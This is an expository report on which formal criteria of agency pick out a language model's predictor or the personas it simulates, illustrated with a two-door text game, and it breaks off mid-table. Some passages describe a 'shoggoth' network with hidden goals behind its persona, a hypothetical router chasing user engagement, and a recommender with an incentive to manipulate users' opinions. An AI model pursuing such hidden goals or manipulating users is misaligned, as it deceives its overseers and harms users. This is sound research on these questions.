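# Language model or simulated persona: which of the two formal criteria of agency pick out

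## Language models and the personas they write

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on very large collections of human writing, and it can then produce stories, arguments and conversations in which characters hold opinions, make plans and pursue goals. This makes it difficult to decide whether to attribute a goal to the character or to the network, because a character may want something when the network has a different goal, or no goal in the world at all.

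The problem matters in practice because much reasoning about AI safety concerns agents, meaning systems that act to bring about particular results. Several researchers have tried to turn this idea into a formal test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Other tests check for incentives to influence the world, or measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. Each test has to be applied to a particular thing, and a language model involves several candidates, including the model itself and the personas it simulates.

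### Prediction, sampling and prompts

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Formally, a model is a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | all tokens so far), which maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token. The trained model, viewed as this function, is a *predictor*.

Training fits this function to existing documents. At each position, the training procedure takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually follows and records a loss of −ln p. It then adjusts the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, to reduce the average loss. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so when a text has several plausible continuations, the model does better to divide probability among them than to give nearly all of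 it to one. This stage uses none of the model's own writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes the model in this phase as a passive observer of a distribution that it cannot affect.

A predictor outputs only probabilities. To produce text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the existing text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The text that a user or developer supplies at the start is the *prompt*. Every later prediction depends on the prompt, so it is a powerful way to control the output. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to different stories on different runs.

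### Two characters from one set of weights

A small text game, which will recur with each of the formal criteria, makes this concrete. A key lies behind the left or the right door with equal chance, and the text states which. The next word is the character's choice of door, and the text then reports whether the character got the key. One prompt introduces Mira, who wants the key and chooses its door with probability 0.8. Another prompt, equally frequent, introduces Ned, who avoids the key and chooses its door with probability 0.2. These numbers are stipulations that keep the arithmetic simple, not measurements of a real model. A predictor that has learned the game perfectly gives these probabilities for the next word:

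| Character in the prompt | Door with the key | Probability of "left" | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | left | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mira | right | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ned | left | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ned | right | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The same weights produce all four rows. The difference between Mira's rows and Ned's comes only from the words in the prompt. Averaged over both prompts, the chosen door holds the key half of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5), as it would if the door were chosen by a coin flip.

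The training loss does not reward getting the key either. On Mira's transcripts, a predictor that gives the key's door a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. If it made Mira a better player by giving the key's door 0.95, the average loss would rise to about 0.64, because one transcript in five would contain a word to which the predictor had given a probability of only 0.05. Training therefore favours a predictor whose Mira misses the key as often as the Mira in the data does.

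### Base models and assistants

Pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, even an instruction. In a comparison in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a small base model continues an instruction as if it were an unfinished passage, while a model with further training carries it out.

Even so, a base model can serve as a simple assistant with the right prompt. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe how a developer embeds the model in a program that alternates between the user's text and the model's, and places a short script at the beginning that introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation of such a script is a helpful reply. One early prompt of this kind, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) mention in *The Persona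 Selection Model*, contained fourteen sample conversations.

Commercial assistants also undergo post-training, for which Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the form of a good reply from examples, using the same prediction loss as the earlier phase. Preference tuning moves the model towards replies that would score highly under a model trained to predict human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that second model with a program, such as a unit test for generated code. Marks and colleagues use "the Assistant" for the character whose turns the model writes in these dialogues, and "AI assistants" for the deployed systems. Post-training may blur the line between network and character. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), Nguyen found that the assistant's preference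 for harmless tasks also skews what many post-trained models predict the user will type. The theory began with the base model, which is the simpler case.

### The rule and what it generates

The best-known version of the distinction between network and character comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus that compares a base model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 to the laws of physics. Physical laws determine how any state of affairs develops, and the things that develop according to them can have properties that the laws lack. For example, a student's failure in an exam is evidence about what the student has learned, not about the laws of physics, even though the student obeys those laws throughout. Similarly, the trained model is a rule that determines how any text develops, token by token, and the people and events in the text develop according to it. In janus's terms,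 the rule is a *simulator* and the things it generates are *simulacra*.

A *persona* is a simulacrum that is a character. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reserve the word for stable profiles of values and traits that recur across contexts. This report uses it more broadly, to include Mira and Ned, for any character that the predictor produces under a given prompt or after further training.

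The comparison led janus to a stronger conclusion. Physics governs both animals and rocks, and a model of human writing must likewise be able to continue a general's speech, a weather report or a table of dates. A predictor can therefore generate things that are not agents, as well as agents with any goal and any level of competence up to the model's own limit. Several agents with opposed goals can share a scene, and the rule that generates them continues after the scene ends and they disappear. The two-door game shows this on a small scale. The same weights can generate a character who seeks the key, a character who avoids it, and a door. After the character chooses, they also generate the report of whether the character got the key, which follows from the key's location and the chosen door and is not anyone's action.

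When a language model is called a "simulator", the simulation is the sampling process, in which the text is the state and the predictor is the rule that leads from one state to the next. The word does not imply that the network contains a working copy of the world from which it reads off the next word. As janus acknowledged, the comparison with physics has a limit. A student's knowledge is in the student's brain, not in the laws of physics, but most of what Mira knows about keys and doors is in the weights, and the prompt adds little more than her name and her wish. It is therefore less obvious than in the physical case that everything agent-like belongs to the character rather than the rule.

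### Authors and roles

janus argued from the training objective and from long use of GPT-3. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, asked what happens inside the network, and made two claims. In the course of prediction, language models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far. These representations then influence what the model writes next, much as a person's state of mind influences what the person writes.

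Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, whose type is not stated. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them. Of the articles that the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear classifier could recover the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Andreas concluded that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something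 to communicate, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next, but that the right internal state makes it behave like a particular author.

For real models, Andreas relied on published experiments. In a network trained on 82 million product reviews, a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and forcing this unit to an extreme value changed the sentiment of the generated review. On a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Andreas stressed that these experiments cover only narrow aspects of belief and desire, and the models are weak by present standards. Beckmann and Butlin review later, broader work in which researchers identified directions in a network's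 internal activity that, when amplified, make its character more malicious or more sycophantic across unrelated topics.

Shanahan and colleagues wanted to keep using everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" for dialogue systems without taking them literally, so they proposed describing what these systems do as role play. An actor who has studied a part in advance is only a rough model for this, because a base model is not fixed to one part. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which the system plays the one who thinks of an object. The system does not choose an object at the start. It generates answers consistent with its previous ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, at any moment there is a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all characters that fit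 the text so far.

Suppose that a transcript of the two-door game omits the character's name and runs for several rounds with the same player. Before the first choice, Mira and Ned are equally likely, and the predictor gives the key's door a probability of 0.5. If the player chooses the key's door, the probability of Mira rises to 0.8, and the prediction for the next round becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second choice of the key's door raises the prediction to about 0.76. The character becomes more definite as the text grows, partly because of which choices are randomly drawn.

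Shanahan and colleagues define the simulator as the base model together with the sampling procedure and the user interface. They hold that it has "no agency of its own" and reject the idea that it is a scheming entity that plays its characters for its own ends. They restrict their analysis to base models and leave open whether the distinction between the simulator and its characters still holds after further training.

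All three accounts attribute goals and beliefs to the characters and hold that the base model as a whole has no coherent set of them. They differ on what a character is. For Andreas it is partly a state of the network, so the account would fail if the network had no internal representation of the author. Shanahan and colleagues expressly take no position on whether such representations exist, and their vocabulary could still be used if none were found. The simulacra janus describes are patterns in the unfolding text, and they include weather and rocks, which the other two accounts do not cover.

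Writers also disagree about how literally to take a character's goals. According to Andreas, a model that simulates goal-directed behaviour has goals in that context in the same sense as a robot's planning software does. janus regards simulated agents as artificial agents of an unfamiliar kind. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a dialogue system acts, but not for itself, although they concede that this difference starts to look moot once the system can send email or use a bank account. Formal criteria avoid part of the dispute because they concern how behaviour depends on goals and consequences, not whether anybody sincerely holds the goal.

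### Candidates for the agent

"The model" and "the character" are rather coarse answers to the question of what the agent is. Philosophers have drawn finer distinctions in asking where a language model's mind would be, if it had one, and most of these also apply to agency.

One candidate is the weights, or the predictor they define, which in the game is the whole table. Beckmann and Butlin survey critics who object that this is an abstract function, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves very differently in different contexts. Choosing the hardware instead does not help much, because providers may route successive messages in one conversation to servers in different places, and a single chip may process many conversations in parallel.

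The weights do change during training, which suggests a larger candidate, the predictor together with its training process. Beckmann and Butlin do not list it, but it matters for agency because the training process responds to how well the model's outputs score, while the finished weights do not.

A single running conversation is smaller than either. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users interact with "quasi-agents", virtual entities bound to the memory thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar view with evidence about the network's internals. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. When Anthropic's model Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet, a representation of the final word, "rabbit", was active before the line began. This stored representation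 steered the words leading up to "rabbit", but a transcript would not preserve it.

A persona can take up only part of a conversation or appear in many. A longer story could contain both Mira and Ned, and Mira appears in every transcript that opens with her name. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider two versions of the persona: the stretch of one conversation in which it is active, and the set of mechanisms in the model that produce it wherever it occurs.

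The *level* of a criterion of agency is the thing one applies it to. The levels that matter most for the formal criteria are the predictor, the predictor with its training process, and the persona. In the two-door game, each transcript has one character from start to finish, so a conversation is one appearance of a persona.

Informal views differ on how much agency the network itself has. At one extreme, Marks and colleagues describe a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system, a neutral engine that runs simulated persons and has no agency of its own. The claim that a predictor is goal-agnostic assumes a similar neutrality, since it means that the predictor has no preferences about the outside world that hold whatever the prompt says. In an intermediate view, a simple mechanism called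 a router selects among personas. If training rewarded user engagement, the router could keep switching to whichever persona holds the user's attention, and so pursue a goal that no single persona has. Marks and colleagues admit that this discussion relies heavily on analogies and that there is no well-established definition of agency.

### Causal graphs, interventions and utility functions

Formal criteria use causal models instead of the analogies. A *causal graph* represents a situation as variables joined by arrows, each showing that one variable directly influences another. The variables in the two-door game are the name in the prompt, the location of the key, the chosen door and the outcome. Arrows run from the name and the location to the chosen door, and from the location and the chosen door to the outcome. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule by which it depends on its direct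 causes. The mechanism for the chosen door is the table of probabilities above, and the mechanism for the outcome is the rule that the character gets the key if the chosen door hides it.

An *intervention* sets a variable to some value from outside and leaves all other mechanisms as they are. This differs from observing the value. Suppose a reader of one of Mira's transcripts sees only that she chose the left door. The probability that the key is behind that door is then 0.8, because her choice is evidence of where the key was. If an experimenter instead overwrites the sampled word with "left", the word is not evidence of the key's location, and the probability stays at 0.5. An experimenter can also intervene on a mechanism, for example by changing the game so that each door yields whatever lies behind the other one.

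A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. In the standard theory, a perfectly rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. Mira's utility function could assign 1 to her having the key and 0 to her not having it, and Ned's could do the reverse. Each then achieves an expected utility of 0.8 by their own measure, compared with 1 for perfect play and 0.5 for a coin toss.

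## Agents as systems that adapt to the effects of their actions

A system can achieve high expected utility without being an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a plumber could. Kenton and colleagues distinguish such accidents from agency by considering what would happen if the world were different. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The firm's choice of price depends on the price's effects, and under the adaptation criterion this dependence makes the firm an agent.

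### The mouse and the cheese

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. Going right gives it a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of getting the cheese and going left gives it 0.30, so the best policy is to go right.

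If q falls to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this goes left. It also goes left if q stays at 0.9 but p falls to 0.25, because aiming for the left-hand square is then the best way to reach the right-hand one. If both p and q change in these ways, the mouse goes right again.

The mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are *object-level variables*, which take a new value in every round. The graph also has a *mechanism variable* for the mechanism behind each of them. The position's mechanism is p, the outcome's is q, and the choice's is the mouse's policy. Much work on causality assumes that mechanisms do not influence each other. For example, the same law relates altitude to air temperature in high countries and low ones. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption and allow arrows between mechanisms. If a change in q leads to a change in the policy,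 an arrow runs from q to the policy, even though the choice comes before the outcome.

Mechanism variables and object-level variables are easiest to tell apart when the mouse plays many rounds and can learn only from earlier ones. A change to a mechanism applies in every round, so the mouse can discover it and settle on a new policy. If an experimenter instead changes an object-level variable, for example by lifting the mouse into the left-hand square, the change affects a single round after the learning is over, so the mouse cannot adapt to it.

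### From experiments to agents

In this example the modeller knows from the start that the mouse is the agent. Kenton and colleagues describe two algorithms for discovering such facts by experiment.

The first algorithm draws the causal graph, including the mechanisms. To find out whether an arrow runs from one variable to another, it varies the one, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the other responds. It then marks some of the arrows between mechanisms as *terminal*. An arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

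- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has made everything that W directly affects independent of W.
- V's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has made everything that V directly affects independent of V.

If an arrow meets the first condition, W matters for its own sake and not only as a means to something downstream. If it meets the second, V adapts because of its own effects.

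The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy is terminal. The cheese outcome affects nothing else in this model, so there are no effects to disconnect, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is likely to be. If the ice throws the mouse left or right at random, regardless of what the mouse chooses, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the cheese and stops doing so. The arrow from the ice to the policy is not terminal, because the mouse would ignore the ice if the mouse's position did not affect whether it got the cheese.

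The second algorithm uses these arrows to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows link them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right diagram under five assumptions:

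- Each agent adopts the best available policy after any change to a mechanism.
- It breaks ties in a fixed order, so it never changes its policy without a reason.
- Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.
- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from every other agent's.

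These assumptions are demanding. Mira misses the key one time in five, so she violates the requirement of a best policy. The algorithm can also find decisions under weaker conditions. The model must include the utility, or some step on the way to it, and this must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also make changes that alter the best policy, in a way that lets the agent respond. However, the algorithm may then also label variables as decisions when they are not.

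### Thermostats and frozen policies

People usually pass the test, because an experimenter can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. A thermostat fails because, if somebody replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, it would still switch the device on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the cooling device would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

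Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. A training process adjusts a policy so that it earns more reward. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and generally will not change if its actions begin to have different effects, but retraining in the altered environment would produce a different policy. The agent is therefore the training process together with the policy it produces, and usually not the policy alone. They consider this important because much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from whatever created it.

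A reader replying to the online summary by Kenton and colleagues objected that most people think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to count a system together with its history as an agent. This is partly a dispute about the word "agent", but it also matters in practice for language models. Training usually ends before anyone uses the model, so an agent that includes the training process has already finished adapting when a user types a prompt.

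Some of the same researchers later described a broader range of systems as agents. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list both reinforcement-learning policies and the simulacra of language models as examples, but they do not work through the test for either.

### Three changes to the two-door game

*Discovering Agents* uses examples such as mice, recommender systems and reinforcement learners, but not language models. This report adds the application of the paper's criterion to the two-door game.

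The test uses the earlier example of an intervention on the outcome's mechanism, a swap that makes each door yield what lies behind the other. The table shows Mira's results with and without the swap, assuming that characters in the training text act sensibly on what they know about the doors.

| Version of the game | Chance that Mira chooses the door hiding the key | Chance that Mira gets the key |
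|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Swap, announced in the prompt | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Swap without notice | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model retrained on stories with a swap that the characters know about | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model retrained on stories with a swap that the characters do not know about | 0.8 | 0.2 |

When the prompt announces the swap, Mira's choice flips. With probability 0.8, she now takes the door that does not hide the key, and she still gets the key 80% of the time. If she had kept choosing as before, she would have got it only 20% of the time. Ned's choice flips too, and he still avoids the key.

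The arrow from the outcome's mechanism to the character's choice is terminal, because the story ends with the outcome and leaves nothing further to disconnect. If the prompt instead says that a coin toss determines whether the character gets the key, whichever door the character opens, the choice no longer responds to the outcome's mechanism, such as a bias in the coin. The algorithm therefore labels the door a decision and the outcome a utility, and the persona counts as an agent. Ned differs from Mira only in the direction of the adaptation, and his game gets the same labels because they show which variable a character cares about but not which value the character prefers.

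If somebody swaps the doors without notice, the predictor receives exactly the same text, and because it is a fixed function of that text, its probabilities don't change. Mira still heads for the door that used to hide the key and now usually misses it, while Ned usually ends up with the key he wanted to avoid. The frozen predictor fails in the same way as a thermostat connected to a cooling device.

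If we allow retraining, we are testing the predictor together with the process that created it. Suppose developers rewrite all the training stories so that the doors work in the swapped way and the characters know it. In these stories Mira takes the other door 80% of the time. The old predictor would have an average loss of −0.8 ln 0.2 − 0.2 ln 0.8, or about 1.33, on her choices. Training lowers the loss to about 0.50 by reversing the probabilities. The predictor with its training process therefore adapts and passes the test, as the reinforcement learner does.

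However, the model's utility is its prediction score, not whether Mira gets the key, as the last row of the table shows. The doors in those stories also work in the swapped way, but no character knows it, so Mira keeps choosing the door that hides the key. The old probabilities for her choice already give the lowest possible loss. Training therefore changes the model's predictions about the outcome but not about her choice, even though she now gets the key only a fifth of the time.

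A different scoring rule, by contrast, would change the predictor even if every story stayed the same. If the loss were 1 − p instead of −ln p, the best prediction would give the more likely door a probability of 1. In text sampled from this predictor, Mira would always get the key and Ned never would. The algorithm would label the prediction as the decision and the score as the utility. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) draws a supervised learner the same way, with the predicted label as its decision and the negative of its loss as its utility.

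This result depends on the type of training. If a later phase of reinforcement learning gave a reward whenever the character got the key, the predictor together with its training process would adapt to any change in how the character could get it.

### The prompt as input and as mechanism

The announced swap changes Mira's choice, but it does not make the predictor an agent. In a causal model of the predictor, the text so far is an object-level variable, and the mechanism is the function from texts to probabilities that the weights define. The announcement changes the text but not the function. In a causal model of the persona, the object-level variables are only the key's location, the chosen door and the outcome. The announcement changes the mechanism of the choice, because it determines which table of probabilities connects the key's location to the chosen door.

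Richens and Everitt use two notations that correspond to these descriptions. The first, π(d | pa, σ), is a single policy that gives the probability of a decision d from the agent's observations, pa, and a description σ of how the environment has changed. The second, π_σ(d | pa), is a family of policies, one for each change. Both give the same probabilities, but a new value of σ is a new input to the single policy, while in the family it selects a different policy.

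The test is easy to pass because we can choose how to describe a system. A thermostat could have a switch marked "cooling device installed" that reverses its behaviour. If we count the switch as part of the mechanism, the thermostat adapts to an announced change just as Mira does. Mira's adaptation is no more impressive than the thermostat's in a game with two doors and one possible swap.

A capable persona could stand out by the range of changes it can handle, including ones that nobody built a switch for. Richens and Everitt prove that a system whose decisions stay nearly optimal under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. To simplify the problem, they assume that the system is told which change has occurred, as an announcement in a prompt would do. Their proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifications,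 although they expect the result to extend to other decisions. If it does, a persona that copes with most announced changes must draw on a causal model of its world. Most of that model would be in the predictor's weights, since the prompt contains only a few sentences about the character and the scene.

MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They propose measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it performs after a change, and how many kinds of change it can handle. A thermostat with a switch and a versatile persona would both adapt, but they would score very differently on these measures.

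### Announced and unannounced changes in real models

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on the adaptation criterion to define intention. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would behave differently once something else guaranteed that outcome. The paper tests OpenAI's GPT-4 by changing the prompt. It treats the model as a "policy oracle", a map from each change in the environment to the policy the system would then follow.

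In one test, the prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already contained the word "banana", the model agreed that it was a great choice. When the user suggested an apple, the model kept hinting at the banana. By this definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". Ward and colleagues attribute the intention to GPT-4, but the goal came from the prompt, so in this report's terms the intention belongs to a persona.

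Another of their examples shows how such a test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed to the model what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

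The same problem could affect the two-door game. A sentence about swapped doors might turn the text into a puzzle or a ghost story, with Mira as a different kind of character. An experimenter would therefore want to compare the swap with announcements that don't change the outcome's mechanism, such as one saying that the doors have been painted a different colour. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the words "agent" and "policy" fit language models. For their demonstrations, they counted any change in the meaning of a reply as a change of policy.

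An unannounced change can still affect a persona through the results of the persona's actions. In an experiment reported in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026), each trial presented one of four nonsense words, and the model had to answer "left" or "right". A correct answer earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. At certain points, all the correct answers reversed without warning. The prompt contained the full record of earlier words, answers and payments, and the model's weights stayed fixed throughout each session.

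On the first trial after a reversal, accuracy fell to nearly zero, below the 0.2 to which Mira's success rate falls after an unannounced swap. In the sessions that Zeng and Wang classify as showing inference, accuracy then rose to about 80% on the next trial, which used a word the model had not yet seen since the reversal. A model that relearned each word separately could not have done this, so a single error must have been enough to reverse the whole set of answers. But Zeng and Wang select these sessions for above-chance accuracy on that same trial, so the 80% does not describe a typical session. Humans produced such sessions much more often than the models did, and larger open-weight models produced them more often than smaller ones.

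*Discovering Agents* shows how to turn such a history into an arrow between mechanisms. A learner chooses among several options in two rounds, and its policy in the second round depends on the result of the first. The modeller removes the first round's choice and result from the graph and merges each first-round mechanism with its counterpart in the second. This leaves a direct arrow from the rule for results to the learner's policy. The same steps apply to a conversation, where the growing text replaces the learner's memory. A persona that plays several rounds can therefore pass the test even when nobody announces the swap, as long as the text reports what happened in earlier rounds.

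Some agents can change their policy after a single event. According to the critical reply to the summary by Kenton and colleagues, this means there is no clear boundary between object-level variables and mechanisms. In Zeng and Wang's experiment, for example, an unpaid answer is an object-level event in one trial and helps determine the policy in the next. One response is to specify a timescale for each change, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest. A language model has at least two relevant timescales, since the persona can adapt within a conversation but the predictor adapts only when developers retrain it.

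### When the model also writes the world

The test is harder to carry out in the two-door game because the predictor writes both the character's choice and the report of the outcome. The experimenter has to change the outcome's mechanism while holding all the others fixed. That mechanism is the set of probabilities that the predictor gives to "she got the key" and "she did not get the key" after each choice. An experimenter can change these through the prompt or the weights, but either change may also affect how Mira chooses. If her choice and the report change together, Mira may be adapting to the new effects of her choice, or the same sentence in the prompt may have changed each separately.

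Kenton and colleagues require a definite procedure for measuring and setting every variable, including the mechanisms. Their example closest to a generated world is a recommender system whose utility depends on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not on real clicks. If developers fitted the user model to past behaviour, a change in how people react to recommendations also changes the mechanism of the predicted clicks, and so the system's policy. An ordinary diagram of decisions and utilities does not show this connection. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a diagram is a safe guide to a system's incentives only when the mechanisms of non-decisions do not depend on other mechanisms. This independence is not guaranteed when one predictor writes an entire text game.

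For example, stories about determined people often end well. A predictor may have learned this pattern better than it has learned how the doors work, and it may report that Mira got the key whichever door she opened. An experimenter can check for this by overwriting the chosen door and generating the report again. If the probabilities of the two reports stay the same, her choice has no effect on the outcome, and she cannot be adapting to its effects, even if her choice looks sensible. The predictor might also apply the announced swap when it writes Mira's choice but not when it writes the report, in which case Mira would have adapted to a rule that does not hold in her world.

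The simplest remedy is to have a program, rather than the predictor, determine the outcome. The program can store the key's location, apply the experimenter's rule and insert the result into the text. The experimenter can then change the rule without changing the weights or the prompt, and can also make a false announcement. If the prompt says that somebody has swapped the doors but they work normally, Mira should choose wrongly at first and correct herself over several rounds.

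Zeng and Wang's experiment had this form, since their program decided what each answer earned. Similarly, when a language model operates software, a real computer carries out its commands and returns the results, so a mechanism outside the predictor determines the outcome.

Recent tests show that these systems adapt incompletely. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that work in a computer terminal in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. Their software, AGNI, identifies an assumption that a successful attempt at a task relied on, such as where a resource is or how a tool behaves. It then changes the environment to make that assumption false and confirms that the task can still be solved. The agents did substantially worse on the altered tasks. They often encountered evidence of the change but did not work out its cause or revise their strategy.

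*AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests agents on environments whose workings change partway through. In 36.3% of the relevant episodes, the agents described the environment in the same way before and after the change. The figure for GPT-6-Luna was 65.6%. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025), agents that received information about how the environment works performed better, and this information was critical in complex settings where their knowledge from pre-training failed.

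A system can meet the adaptation criterion without noticing every change, so these failures do not rule out agency. They show, however, that an announced swap is an easier test. A persona may respond well when the prompt describes a change, yet carry on as before when it has to infer the change from a tool's output. An evaluation in which every change is announced could therefore overestimate how well a persona adapts to its actual environment.

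### Characters with the same aim

The second algorithm also determines how many agents there are, and Kenton and colleagues give an example in which it gets the number wrong. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot each make two decisions, and both receive the same utility. Only the human knows what the human wants, so the robot has to infer it from the human's decisions. Terminal arrows run from the shared utility to all four decisions, so the algorithm assigns all of them to one agent. The game violates the assumption that each agent has a separate group of decisions and utilities. Kenton and colleagues hope to correct this in future work, perhaps with a condition on what an agent remembers from one decision to the next.

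The same thing would happen to characters in a story. Suppose only Mira's friend Tess can see where the key is. Tess wants Mira to have it, so she gives her a hint before Mira chooses a door. Tess and Mira know different things, and either could appear in a story without the other. But both adapt to the rule that determines whether Mira gets the key, so the algorithm would count them as one agent.

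Rivals can merge in the same way. Suppose Ned may lock one of the doors before Mira chooses. Both characters then adapt to the same outcome, and a causal model without separate variables for what each wants would treat them as a single agent. Conversely, a character with two unrelated aims, and separate decisions for each, would count as two agents.

The number of agents the algorithm finds can therefore differ from the number of personas. If many copies of one assistant work on the same software project and all adapt to whether it succeeds, the algorithm would treat them as one agent. If each copy had its own project, the algorithm would find as many agents as projects, even though the weights and the persona would be the same in both cases.

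## Incentives to influence the world, for the predictor and for the persona

Kenton and colleagues use experiments to find out which variables are decisions and which are utilities. An *influence diagram* is a causal graph in which the modeller has already marked the decisions and utilities. The modeller can then work out from the arrows alone which parts of the world an agent with those decisions and utilities would gain by influencing. For the two-door game, the answer depends on whether the diagram describes the predictor or Mira.

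### Paths from a decision to a utility

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, divide the variables of a causal graph into decisions, utilities and chance variables. A decision has no mechanism until the agent chooses a policy for it, and the arrows into it show what the agent can observe before choosing. No arrows leave a utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same notation to formalise the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

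*Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want only the direct effect, but the system might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

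An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X means, roughly, that the agent's decision matters to its utility because of what the decision does to X. To define this exactly, Everitt and colleagues compare two quantities. The first is the expected utility of an optimal policy, given what the agent has observed. The second is the expected utility if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else that the decision affects stayed the same. There is an incentive to control X if the two differ for every optimal policy π*:

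E[U with X as it would be under d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

In the recommender example, we imagine that the user sees the same posts as before but holds the opinions that different posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system has an incentive to control the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, under this definition, a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from the decision through X to a utility. The recommender's diagram has such a path, from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the clicks. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but they are not on a path from the decision, because the posts come too late to change them.

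The test can rule out the incentive, because without a path no probabilities can produce it. A path means only that some probabilities would produce the incentive, and the actual ones may not. For example, the system would have no reason to change a user's opinions if those opinions made no difference to what the user clicked.

### Two diagrams of one story

The predictor's diagram describes pre-training, where the document already exists. The predictor observes the text so far, which gives the character's name and the key's location. Its decision is a pair of probabilities for the next word. Its utility is its score, ln p (the negative of the training loss), where p is the probability it gave the word the document's author wrote. The author's word and the key's location determine the report that follows. The only arrow from the prediction leads to the score, so in this diagram the prediction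 cannot affect the author's word or the key.

In Mira's diagram, she observes the key's location and decides which door to open. Her choice and the key's location determine whether she gets the key, which determines her utility.

| | Predictor in pre-training | Mira |
|---|---|---|
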